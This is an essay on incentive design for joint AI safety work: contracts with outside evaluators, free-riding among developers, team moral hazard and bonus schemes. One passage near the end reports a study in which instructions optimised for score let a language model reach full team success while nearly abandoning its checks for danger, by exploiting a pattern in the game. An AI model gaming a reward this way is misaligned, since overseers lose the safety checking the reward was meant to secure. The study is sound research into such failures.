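# Incentives in joint AI safety work: how to pay, check and keep together partly independent contributors

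## Who contributes to joint safety work, and why their interests differ

AI safety work is the research, testing and engineering that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, do much of this work themselves, but they also exchange findings with competitors, pay into common bodies and have outside firms test their models. Research groups and government institutes contribute too. All of these contributors benefit when anyone catches a dangerous model in time, but careful work costs money, and each has its own budget and reputation to protect. Economists have long studied this mixture of shared and private interests in firms, partnerships and public works, asking which payments, checks and agreements make it worthwhile for each party to do its share when nobody can fully see what the others do.

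There is little direct evidence from AI safety. Much of it is announcements and press reports from autumn 2026, which describe the terms people agreed to but contain very little about how well the work went.

### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a developer engages a contractor. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and their safeguards from inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in capacity for this work over five years. A month later, Anthropic took in six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own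 risk assessment teams. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI describes such outsiders as a protection against self-confirmation. Money is only part of what these agreements provide, since evaluators also value access and the right to publish.

Rival developers can also contribute as equals. Each decides for itself how long to test a model, which findings to publish and whether to delay a release, and those decisions affect the others. No one can order a competitor to do more or withhold payment if it doesn't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in this position in September 2026 when they discussed common standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they had in mind something like the self-regulatory body that oversees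 brokers and investment firms in the United States.

If such talks succeed, they can produce a joint body that its members fund and that hires others to do the work. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry (OpenAI, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety*, 2019). AI developers already have the Frontier Model Forum, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a new body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They had not yet decided whether it would assess models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety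 Body By Early 2027* (2026). A joint body has two incentive problems, because its members must be willing to pay and disclose information, and the people it hires must be willing to work carefully.

### What makes contributors partly independent

A department inside a company may have ambitions of its own, but management can reassign its staff, read its files or close it, and nobody has that much power over an outside contributor. The parties may all want a safe model but differ in their other goals. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. METR asked for private staff interviews and timely publication. Anthropic eventually gave up any veto over METR's findings but kept the right to make narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in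 public. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need approval to publish.

Both sides have private information, which is another source of independence. Only the contractor knows how hard its people really looked, and the developer knows its own models and staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to further employees. But under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what it hears from them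 only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Many contributors also have more than one funder or client. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic is both a client of Accenture and a supplier to it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially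 or operationally. It is unclear whether a firm with both ties meets this standard.

Contributors can also leave or never join, so asking too much of them may drive them away. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, ETV Bharat reports. Some contractors stay only for a short time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months.

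### A test that three contributors secure

As a small example of these conflicts, suppose that a model will be tested on its ability to break into computer systems. The test must run in a closed environment so that the model cannot attack real targets. Three contributors each secure one part of this environment: the network barrier, the access keys, and the monitoring that would stop a runaway test. Careful work costs each contributor 1 unit of money. A part is certain to be sound if the work on it is careful, and otherwise is sound with probability 1/2, independently of the other parts. The test is safe only if all three parts are sound.

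| Careful contributors | Chance of a safe test | Gain from one more careful contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | none left |

Every careful contributor doubles the chance of a safe test. Care is therefore worth most when the others are careful too, and one careless party can halve the value of everyone else's work. For the group as a whole, full care is the best plan once a safe test is worth more than 24/7, or about 3.4, to everyone concerned combined. But each contributor compares the cost of care, which is 1, with its own gain rather than the group's.

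Real environments are messier. A single mistake can break several parts at once, and care comes in degrees.

### Terms from the economics of incentives

A *principal* wants work done and sets the terms, and an *agent* does the work. When Apollo Research examines OpenAI's models, OpenAI is the principal and Apollo is the agent. *Hidden effort*, which economists also call moral hazard, is care that takes effort and that the party paying for it cannot observe. For instance, a developer can see that a network barrier exists, but not whether the engineers tried every route through it.

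A principal who can't observe effort has to make careful work pay. Suppose for now that a later inspection reliably shows whether the barrier was sound, and that the developer offers the contributor responsible for it a fixed fee *f* plus a bonus *b* if it was. Careful work then leaves the contributor with *f* + *b* − 1, and careless work with *f* + *b*/2 on average. The *incentive constraint* requires that careful work leave the contributor at least as well off as careless work, so the bonus must be at least 2. The *participation constraint* requires that the whole offer be at least as good as the contributor's best alternative. A testing firm with plenty of other work will want a higher fixed fee, but the bonus needed to keep it careful stays the same.

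If the alternative is worth nothing, the cheapest contract in theory has a bonus of 2 and a fee of −1, so the contributor puts down a deposit of 1 and on average just covers its costs. A small nonprofit may have no money for a deposit. A limit on what a party can lose is called *limited liability*. When it rules out negative fees, the developer must pay 2 for work that costs 1. Developers' losses can be limited too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) observes that a company may give catastrophes too little weight if its ability to pay limits what a catastrophe would cost it.

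A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose the three contributors are now rival developers with no one paying them, and a safe test is worth 3 to each. If two are careful, care by the third raises the chance of safety from 1/2 to 1. That gains the third developer 1.5 at a cost of 1, so it will be careful too. If the other two are careless, care gains it only 3/8, which is less than the cost, so it will be careless too. Universal care and universal carelessness are therefore both equilibria, although each developer gets 2 under universal care and only 3/8 under universal carelessness.

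A *public good* is something that everyone can use once it exists, whether or not they contributed to it. A published method for detecting models that hide their abilities during tests would be an example. *Free-riding* means contributing less to a shared result because others will do the work. If the value of a safe test falls to 1.5 for each developer, each does better by free-riding. A careless developer gets 0.75 when the other two are careful, but would get only 0.5 by being careful too. All three have the same incentive, so all are careless and each gets about 0.19, compared with the 0.5 each would get if all were careful.

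### Why safety work is hard to reward

The bonus of 2 depended on an inspection that could tell sound work from unsound. Such inspections are rarely available in safety work, because failures are rare and success produces no visible event. Suppose that even an unsafe environment produces a visible accident only once in a hundred tests, and that the developer can pay only for the absence of accidents. If the other two contributors are careful, one contributor's carelessness lowers the chance of a test without an accident from 100% to 99.5%, so the bonus needed to make care worthwhile rises from 2 to 200. Waiting longer for accidents would give the developer better information but, as Askell and colleagues object, it leaves the public exposed in the meantime, and some failures may be irreversible.

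Measuring safety directly is hard too. Buyers cannot judge a complex model for themselves, just as passengers cannot check aviation software. Askell and colleagues added in 2019 that developers are not much better placed, because neural networks are difficult to interpret and nobody can try every possible input. Testing has advanced a good deal since then, but in September 2026 Anthropic still found no standards for what embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a developer) should see or how they should report. Without such standards, it is hard to base an evaluator's reward on meeting them.

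Much of the benefit of safety work also goes to parties who pay nothing for it. Safer models protect people who never use them, just as better brakes protect pedestrians as well as the driver who bought them. Rivals benefit too, because an accident at one developer can damage trust in all of them. OpenAI gives this kind of shared damage as a reason for the nuclear industry's joint effort after Three Mile Island. A developer that counts only its own gain from preventing accidents will therefore spend too little on safety.

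Some safety work also improves capabilities. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training for both debugging and alignment (getting models to behave as intended). Finding a fault early may make a model both safer and more useful. This makes safety harder to reward, because a developer would probably do the commercially useful part anyway. Money offered for "safety" may therefore fund little new work and leave work with no commercial use underfunded.

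### Safety as a collective action problem

Armstrong and colleagues had pointed out by 2016 that a race between AI developers could become a race to the bottom on safety. In 2019 Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, drew on that work to analyse responsible development as a collective action problem between companies. They argue that companies in most industries make their products reasonably safe because unsafe ones lose customers, bring lawsuits and attract regulators. These pressures appear weaker for AI, and competition weakens them further if being first is valuable and money spent on safety could have been spent on speed. If one company cuts its safety work to get ahead and its rivals cut theirs to keep up, they finish in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems. This is a collective action problem because all would be better off if all cooperated, yet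 each expects to do better by not cooperating. Cooperating here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, and companies that do so can still compete in everything else.

Their model gives a company the payoff *a* if both it and its rival cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does. If *p* is the probability that the rival cooperates, cooperation is the better choice when

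*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five changes therefore help: more trust (a higher *p*), a larger shared gain (*a*), a smaller loss for a developer that is careful alone (*b*), a smaller advantage from exploiting a careful rival (*c*), and a worse outcome when everyone is careless (*d*). More trust is not always enough. In the example where a safe test is worth 3 to each developer, confidence in the others is enough to make care worthwhile. If the test is worth only 1.5, that confidence doesn't help, because each developer does better by being careless whatever the others do. Only a change in the payoffs will help in that case.

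Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their argument rests on assumptions. Latecomers can copy a leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and companies have much less reason to race if being first brings little advantage. Drug companies also hurry to market without safety generally collapsing, which the three authors attribute to regulation, liability and market pressure. Companies that meet repeatedly can reward and punish one another, so a single-round model probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how much safety work competition has displaced.

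When Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-level access in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. This was an unusual case of competition strengthening safety commitments. Two months later, OpenAI announced a programme that many researchers considered narrower than the pledge, according to Boise State Public Radio. Carrying out such a promise is harder than making it, and outsiders can see much less of that work.

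## Paying for a joint result: why shared rewards produce too little effort

A developer that cannot see how carefully each contributor works may still see what they achieve together. The obvious way to pay them is to reward the joint result and let them divide the money. A contributor who works harder then does all of the extra work but receives only part of the money it brings in, so each has a reason to do less than would be best for the group. Economists have worked out how much effort is lost this way and what it would take to restore it.

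### A monitor who keeps what is left over

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described two men lifting heavy cargo onto a truck. The day's load is easy to weigh, but the weight doesn't show how much each man lifted. They called this *team production*. A man who eases off gets the full benefit of working less, while both men share the loss in output, so each is tempted to do less than both would like.

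Alchian and Demsetz's answer was a specialist who watches the others, sets their pay and can replace them. The specialist might slack too, so they gave this person the *residual*, which is whatever remains after the others have received their agreed pay. A monitor who overlooks careless work then loses their own money. In their view, this explains why the classical business firm has an owner who supervises the workers and keeps the profit. *Monitoring in Teams* (Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach, 2008) models such monitoring as a change in private incentives, so that a worker who would otherwise gain by free-riding earns more by putting in effort.

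All this depends on a monitor who can judge work by watching it. Legros (1989) gives the example of a lawyer, whose performance is hard to assess even though anyone can count the hours spent on a case. A developer has the same difficulty with a contractor that searches a model for dangerous abilities. The developer can count the prompts the contractor tried but may not know which ones it should have tried.

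### Why dividing the output cannot work

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied what happens when pay can depend only on the team's total output. Give contributor *i* the share *sᵢ* of that output. The contributor will add effort until the last bit of it costs as much as it earns:

*sᵢ* × marginal output = marginal cost.

For the group as a whole, effort is worth adding until

marginal output = marginal cost.

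The two conditions agree only if *sᵢ* is 1, so efficiency requires every contributor to receive the full value of any extra output. But budget balance requires payments to add up to exactly what the contributors produced, so the shares sum to 1 and cannot all be 1 when there are two or more contributors.

Take three contributors whose output is the sum of their efforts, and let an effort of *e* cost *e*²/2. The marginal cost is then *e* and the marginal output is 1, so efficient effort is 1 each. Output is 3, the costs come to 1.5, and a surplus of 1.5 remains. With equal shares, each contributor stops at an effort of 1/3. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to about 0.83. Unequal shares do no better, because each contributor's effort equals its share and total effort is therefore always 1. Adding contributors doesn't raise output either:

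| Contributors | Effort of each under equal shares | Total output | Surplus | Efficient surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.92 | 3 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 |

This argument uses calculus, so it rules out only payment rules that change smoothly with output. A contract could contain jumps, such as a prize for reaching a certain level of output. For this reason, *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) calls the calculus version a "fake proof" and works through a proof that covers every possible rule.

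The example shows how the longer proof works. A contributor who cuts effort from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.095, and output drops from 3 to 2.9. Output is 2.9 whichever of the three cut effort, so the contract cannot penalize only the one responsible. To deter all three, it must pay each of them at least 0.095 less at an output of 2.9 than at 3, a total cut of at least 0.285. Under budget balance, however, total pay falls by exactly as much as output, which is 0.1, so no way of dividing the money can deter all three.

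### A bonus that the whole group can lose

One solution is to make the group lose more than the value of the missing output when it falls short. Suppose each of three contributors receives 1 if output reaches 3 and nothing otherwise. If the other two work fully, the third earns 1 at a cost of 0.5 by doing the same. Any less effort forfeits the entire bonus, so full effort is an equilibrium. Under Border's general rule, each bonus must exceed that contributor's cost of efficient effort, and the bonuses must add up to less than the efficient output. In the example, any bonus above 0.5 and below 1 meets both conditions, and a bonus of exactly 1 also works.

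If output is 2.9, the contributors are supposed to give up all of it, but they would much rather divide it. If they expect to divide it, the threat of losing it doesn't deter them, and each cuts effort again. Someone outside the group must therefore hold the right to the output and prefer keeping it to letting them share it.

Even a credible threat does not rule out other equilibria. If two contributors do nothing, the third would have to produce all 3 units itself, at a cost of 4.5, for a bonus of 1, so it will do nothing too. The three could also settle on efforts of 1.4, 1.4 and 0.2, which cost them 0.98, 0.98 and 0.02. Any of them would lose the bonus of 1 by doing less and gain nothing by doing more, so no one changes its effort, but the group spends 1.98 on work it could have done for 1.5.

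Luck is a further problem for group bonuses. If chance can move output by up to 2 in either direction, with every amount equally likely, an extra unit of effort raises the probability of reaching a target by at most a quarter. To make full effort worthwhile, the bonus must then be at least 4 for each contributor, or 12 in all, but three contributors working fully never produce more than 5. This kind of bonus suits results that depend mostly on effort and is a poor way to reward the absence of rare accidents.

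The problem is harder when team members dislike risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that group penalties do not generally produce efficient effort in such teams. He also examined a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one when output is low. The spared member can receive what the others lose, so the money stays in the group. Rasmusen showed that this contract achieves efficiency in a wider range of cases than any other that balances the budget, though a team of evaluators might be reluctant to accept it.

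### An outsider who takes up the difference

The other fix pays every contributor the full value of any extra output and recovers the money through a fixed fee. In the example, an outside claimant takes the output, pays each of the three contributors the full value of that output, and charges each a fee of 2. If all work fully, the claimant receives 3 in output and 6 in fees and pays out 9, so it breaks even. Each contributor receives 3, pays 2 and puts in effort worth 0.5, so it gains 0.5.

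A contributor now gains a full unit of money from each unit of effort, so it chooses an effort of 1 whatever the others do, which removes the bad equilibria of the group bonus. Nobody has to set a target, and chance does not distort the incentive as long as the contributors care only about their average income.

They do need money, because if output is zero, each owes 2 and receives nothing. If chance again moves output by up to 2, pay after the fee ranges from −1 to 3 even when all three contributors work fully. Holmstrom also suggested that partners could post bonds equal to the value of the efficient output and then each receive everything the team produces. Legros objected that this leaves it unclear who would be penalised, and what would happen to the bonds, if output fell short.

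The claimant may also have an incentive to make the joint work fail. When one contributor stops working, output drops to 2, and the claimant holds 8 but pays out only 6. It gains 2 from the failure, which is enough to bribe a contributor to slack.

Holmstrom argued that the principal's role in solving the free-rider problem is to run schemes in which the payments to contributors do not add up to the value of their output. He concluded that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate should have an advantage over partnerships that divide their output among the members. In Alchian and Demsetz's account, the owner earns the residual by watching the workers, whereas Holmstrom's principal need not watch anyone but must be able to receive money that the contributors lose.

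### When a group can do without an outsider

Some partnerships, unlike the three contributors, can share their whole output and still work efficiently. Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, found the exact condition for this when output depends only on effort and not on luck. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, restates it. For any level of output, the condition considers the effort each contributor would need to produce that output while the others work efficiently. The output minus the total cost of those efforts must never exceed the efficient surplus. In the example, output would be 2.9 if any one contributor worked only 0.9, at a cost of 0.405. Subtracting that cost for all three contributors leaves about 1.69, which is more than the efficient surplus of 1.5, so the condition fails. Miller notes that it fails in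 most of the smooth cases that economists usually study.

It often holds when contributors choose among a few distinct actions. Suppose three contributors' parts are worth 1, 1.2 and 1.4, and each either does its part or doesn't. If the total is 1.2 short, the second contributor didn't do its part, and its fine can go to the other two. Legros adds that identifying someone who did *not* cause the shortfall is enough, because that person can receive what the others lose.

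All-or-nothing choices can help even without such clues, as in the closed test environment with three parts, each of which a contributor secures carefully or carelessly. This example lies outside Legros and Matthews's model because the outcome depends partly on luck. One careless contributor lowers the chance of a safe test from 1 to 1/2, and care costs 1, so each contributor must gain at least 2 from a safe test for care to be worthwhile. If a safe test is worth 6 or more in total, equal shares achieve this without an outside claimant. If it is worth between about 3.4 and 6, full care is still best for the group, but no division of the value will get all three contributors to take care.

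Efficient sharing is also possible when the smallest input determines output, which economists call a *Leontief technology*. Security work resembles this when an attacker will find the weakest part. Suppose output is three times the lowest of the three efforts. Under equal shares, a contributor who falls behind the others lowers its own pay by as much as it lowers output per head, so an effort of 1 by everyone is an equilibrium. But every lower common effort is an equilibrium too, because working harder than the least careful member adds nothing to output. The contributors have no reason to free-ride on careful partners, but they still need to trust that their partners will be careful.

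Legros and Matthews found that even many smooth partnerships can come close to efficiency if one partner occasionally slacks on purpose. In a version with two partners, output is the sum of their efforts, the costs are *e*²/2 as before, and both should choose an effort of 1. One partner works fully 99 times in 100 and does nothing otherwise, with pay that exactly covers its effort either way. Output then falls below 1 only if the other partner slacks, and the contract can make that partner pay the first a fine when it does. Because this can happen only when the first partner does nothing, one time in a hundred, the fine has to be about 25, more than twelve times the full output. The partners lose only half a percent of the efficient surplus. Legros and Matthews show that how much the partners can be made to pay limits how close they can get to efficiency. As Miller points out, the threatened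 punishments grow without limit as the loss approaches zero. A partnership with little money will therefore have to accept a larger loss.

Better information can replace large fines. Miller showed that three or more partners can reach full efficiency with a balanced budget and limited losses if one of them can see what at least one other does. With our three contributors and an efficient output of 3, his scheme could pay 1.1 to the observer, 0.9 to the observed contributor and 1 to the third. The observer reports whether it and the observed contributor both did their parts. If output falls short after a good report, the third contributor must be at fault and gets nothing. After a bad report, the observed contributor gets nothing, the observer gets 0.1 and the third gets the rest. All three then do best by working fully.

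A weakness of the scheme is that the third contributor has a good reason to pay the observer to lie. When output is 3, the observer receives 1.1 whether it reports honestly or falsely accuses its neighbour, but a false accusation would raise the third contributor's pay from 1 to 1.9.

Several measures of the result can serve a similar purpose. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, extends the problem to results with several dimensions. The condition depends on the total number of separate things the contributors choose, divided by one less than the number of contributors. If this ratio is less than the number of dimensions of output, a balanced and efficient scheme with limited liability exists in all but special cases. With three contributors who each choose one level of effort, the ratio is 3/2, so two measures are enough but one is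 not. For example, a developer might separately record how many attempts to escape a test environment the barrier blocked and how quickly the monitoring caught the rest. That will help only if carelessness by different contributors affects the two numbers differently.

### What happens when groups share their pay

*Productivity Under Group Incentives* (Nalbantian and Schotter, 1994; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1997) is a laboratory study of group pay. It compared simple revenue sharing with target-based schemes such as profit sharing and productivity gainsharing, with tournaments, and with monitoring. Schemes that rewarded relative performance outperformed those based on targets. Monitoring could produce high effort only when the chance of inspection was high, which made it expensive.

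They also found that a group's performance under one scheme depended on its history under the previous one. One would expect this if payment schemes have several equilibria, since members who have seen each other slack have reason to expect more of it. A developer may therefore be unable to fix a team with a poor record by switching to a well-designed bonus. But the participants performed laboratory tasks for modest sums and had neither the professional pride nor the outside reputation of a safety researcher.

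*Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity* (Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan, 2003) studies a garment plant over three years as sewing workers moved from individual piece rates to teams that shared a group piece rate. Productivity rose by 14% on average, which seems to contradict the theory that dividing the pay for each garment encourages free-riding.

Part of the explanation is that a worker on an individual piece rate earns nothing by helping a slower colleague or clearing a bottleneck, whereas team pay makes both worthwhile. Gains were largest in the earliest teams and shrank as more workers joined, which Hamilton and his colleagues took as a sign that the first to join had more of the skills needed for cooperation. High-ability workers tended to join first, even though many of them earned less as a result. Among teams with the same average ability, those with a wider mix were more productive,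 perhaps because members learned from each other.

This evidence is consistent with Holmstrom's theorem, which compares shared pay with the best possible effort, not with the individual pay a firm actually uses. Workers in the same team can also see one another, so they are closer to Miller's partners than to contributors who know only the total. The plant reorganised the work along with the pay, so it is hard to credit the whole gain to incentives. In safety work, shared pay may be better than individual pay when contributors need to help each other, as people securing connected parts of a test environment do.

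The most direct test of how an agent's share of the reward affects its effort involves AI systems. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game in which each agent must choose an option without knowing which one is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out, by paying a cost and giving up a reward of its own. It can then post a warning. To isolate the effect of pay, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script, so that helping always led to team success and refusing always led to failure. Success was worth 1 in total, and the agent's share of it varied from trial to trial. The reward for ignoring the partner was 0.35. An agent that cares only about its own pay should help when its share exceeds 0.35 plus the cost of finding out. If that cost is 0.10, such an agent should help only when its share exceeds 0.45, although helping benefits the pair even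 when the share is far smaller.

Five models each made 3,015 decisions across nine levels of cost. Three of them began to help in most cases at a share very close to the predicted one. The average error was 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never helped when it would lose 0.05 on balance and always helped when it would gain 0.05. Between the same two points, Nemotron went from helping in none of 405 decisions to helping in 404.

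Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5 helped more than half the time at every share that Malenfant tried. When helping reduced its own payoff, Fable still helped in 97.9% of decisions, and Opus did in 46.3%, even though its boundary was accurate. Both models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

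The evidence does not show that Fable is a reliable partner. When two copies played the whole game without a script, the rate at which Fable looked for dangers fell from 55.6% when looking was free to 5.6% when it cost 0.15, and the pair never succeeded, whatever the cost of looking. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, caution that people respond to well-designed pay, but an AI agent's response to incentives is less clear and depends on its training. Malenfant's results are good evidence that some models follow an explicit comparison of payoffs, but weak evidence about companies, which rarely know their share of the benefit so precisely.

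In another part of Malenfant's study, rewarding a joint result produced that result without the checking that was supposed to secure it, which could happen with any such reward. He used an automatic method to rewrite the models' instructions to raise their score in the game. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which it looked for dangers fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the game, in which the option that looked most valuable was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when he broke the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

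### Who could use these repairs

A group bonus requires an outsider, and a developer that hires contractors already fills that role. In the example, it could offer each of the three contractors slightly more than 0.5 if their joint output reaches 3. This would cost it a little over 1.5 in total, and it would keep the rest. The contractors don't have to put up any money in advance. If they miss the target, the developer keeps both the bonuses and the unfinished work, so it has little reason to waive the penalty.

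However, the developer can affect the result, unlike a pure outsider. Contractors who test its model depend on the developer for access and information, and the developer saves the money for their bonuses if they fail. Apollo's team, for instance, cannot speak freely with everyone at OpenAI. A fair contract would have to pay the bonus, or at least extend the deadline, when the developer causes the delay.

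Full marginal pay with a fee is much less practical, because contractors must be able to bear larger losses as the stakes grow. If a failed test could cause $1 billion in damage, each contractor would risk losing the full $1 billion, and few could afford that or would agree to it.

Developers who work together as equals have no owner who can act as the outsider. They often can't forfeit their joint result either, because avoiding an accident benefits all of them automatically. They can only put their own money at risk. In the earlier example, a safe test is worth 1.5 to each of three rival developers, too little to make any of them careful. Suppose each deposits slightly more than 0.5 with a third party, which returns the money if the test environment proves sound and otherwise gives it to someone outside the group. If the other two are careful, a developer that is also careful raises its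 chance of gaining 1.5 and recovering its deposit from 1/2 to 1. That increase is worth just over 1 and care costs 1, so it becomes an equilibrium for all three to be careful.

The deposits must leave the group when the environment proves unsound. If the third party divided them equally among the developers, each would get its own money back and the deposits would create no incentive. It is also still an equilibrium for all three developers to be careless, because one that is careful alone raises the chance of safety by only 1/8. All three would lose their deposits seven times out of eight, so rivals who doubt one another may refuse to pay in.

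The developers could instead appoint one of their own as manager. Legros suggested that partners might take turns in the role, with the current manager receiving what the others forfeit. A developer acting as manager would judge its competitors and profit from their failures, so the others would probably want an outside check on its findings. Miller's scheme needs less authority, since it may be enough for one developer to see another's work. But rivals would have to show each other their safety work, and Anthropic does not show its models' architecture even to outside evaluators.

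## Private rewards: individual, unequal and secret bonuses

A bonus for joint success can make it an equilibrium for everyone to work carefully, but everyone neglecting the work can remain an equilibrium too. A developer that hires contractors has a remedy that rival developers lack, because it signs a separate contract with each contractor. Even if it sees only whether the joint work succeeded, it can promise each contributor a different sum for success and keep that sum secret from the others. Such private rewards are usually money, although early access to findings or benefits reserved for members of a consortium can have a similar effect. They help by changing what each contributor expects the others to do, although they do not reveal who worked.

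Take the closed test environment again, with one firm responsible for the network barrier, one for the access keys and one for the monitoring. Careful work costs a firm 1, and each neglected part halves the chance of a safe test. If the developer promises each firm 2 for a safe test, care is just worthwhile for a firm when the other two are careful. If the other two are careless, care raises the chance only from 1/8 to 1/4, which is worth 0.25, so the firm will be careless too. The same three contracts can therefore produce a test that is certain to be safe or one that is safe one time in eight. (The bonuses in this section are the amounts at which a firm is exactly indifferent, so the developer would have to pay slightly more.)

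### Three identical firms, three different bonuses

The developer can remove the bad equilibrium by paying the firms unequally, as Winter (2024) explains in *Incentives and Discrimination*, lecture slides on a result he published in 2004. The developer offers the barrier firm a bonus of 8. Even if both other firms are careless, the barrier firm's care raises the chance of a safe test by 1/8, and 1/8 of 8 covers the cost of its care. The keys firm can see this contract, so it knows the barrier firm will be careful. Its care adds at least 1/4 to the chance of a safe test, so a bonus of 4 is enough. The monitoring firm knows both others will be careful and needs only 2. Each bonus is the cost of care divided by the amount that firm's care raises the chance of success when only the firms before it in the order are careful. The total is 14, and full care is the only equilibrium, which economists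 call *unique implementation*.

No cheaper set of public bonuses does this. At least one firm must get 8 or more, because otherwise no firm would be careful alone and neglect by all three would remain an equilibrium. A second firm then needs at least 4 to be careful without counting on the third. The third needs at least 2 even when both others are careful. Equal public bonuses would have to be 8 each, or 24 in all.

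After paying for their work, the firms earn 7, 3 and 1 for doing the same thing equally well. If they are identical, the developer can give the bonus of 8 to any of them. If they are not, tiny differences determine who gets it. Winter calculates that with costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the cheapest scheme pays 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, so the firm with the lowest cost gets almost twice as much as a nearly identical firm. Tiny differences in the importance of the tasks have the same effect. If neglected parts are sound with probabilities 0.5, 0.5001 and 0.5002, the bonuses are 7.995, 3.999 and 2.001, and the largest goes to the firm whose carelessness would do slightly more damage.

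The unequal scheme costs the developer 8 more than bonuses of 2 each, but it ensures full care. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely neglect is under bonuses of 2 and how much a safe test is worth. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that those bonuses will end in general neglect, the unequal scheme is worthwhile once a safe test is worth more than about 24 to the developer. If the developer puts the chance at one in ten, the test must be worth more than about 97.

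It may be cheaper to let the contributors coordinate, since Winter also shows that bonuses of 2 are enough if they can change their plans together. Each firm expects 0.25 if all three neglect their work and earns 1 if all three take care, so they would all switch if they could agree to do so and believe one another. If a developer's contractors already know and trust each other, a joint planning meeting might achieve as much as paying the extra 8.

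### Work that reinforces and work that overlaps

Winter's result depends on contributors' efforts reinforcing one another, as they do in the test environment. He proves that every lowest-cost scheme pays each contributor a different amount if and only if each additional contributor adds more than the one before. Equal bonuses cost the least when the last contributor adds no more than any earlier one.

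Some safety work overlaps in this way. Suppose three firms search a model for the same hidden flaw and file one joint report. A careful firm finds the flaw with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and a careless firm never finds it. The report then contains the flaw with probability 0, 1/2, 3/4 or 7/8, depending on how many firms are careful. When the other two firms are careful, a firm's own care adds only 1/8, so getting all three to be careful takes a bonus of 8 times the cost of care for each firm. That bonus gives a firm even more reason to be careful if it expects the others to be careless, because its care then adds more. Distrust among the firms therefore doesn't weaken their incentives, and the developer gains nothing by ranking them.

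The difficulty now is how large the bonuses must be. Firms that duplicate each other's searches are expensive to motivate because each knows that the others will probably find the flaw anyway.

### Keeping each firm unsure of its place

When each contributor's effort makes the others' effort more productive, unequal pay is the cheapest way to guarantee that everyone contributes, but only if everyone can see everyone's contract. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021) studied the same team with secret offers and found that giving identical contributors identical bonuses is strictly cheaper than paying them unequally.

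The construction uses a lottery. In the test environment, the developer could draw a starting number between 1 and 100, take that number and the next two, and give one of the three to each firm at random. Each firm would learn its own number and bonus, and all the firms would know the rules of the lottery.

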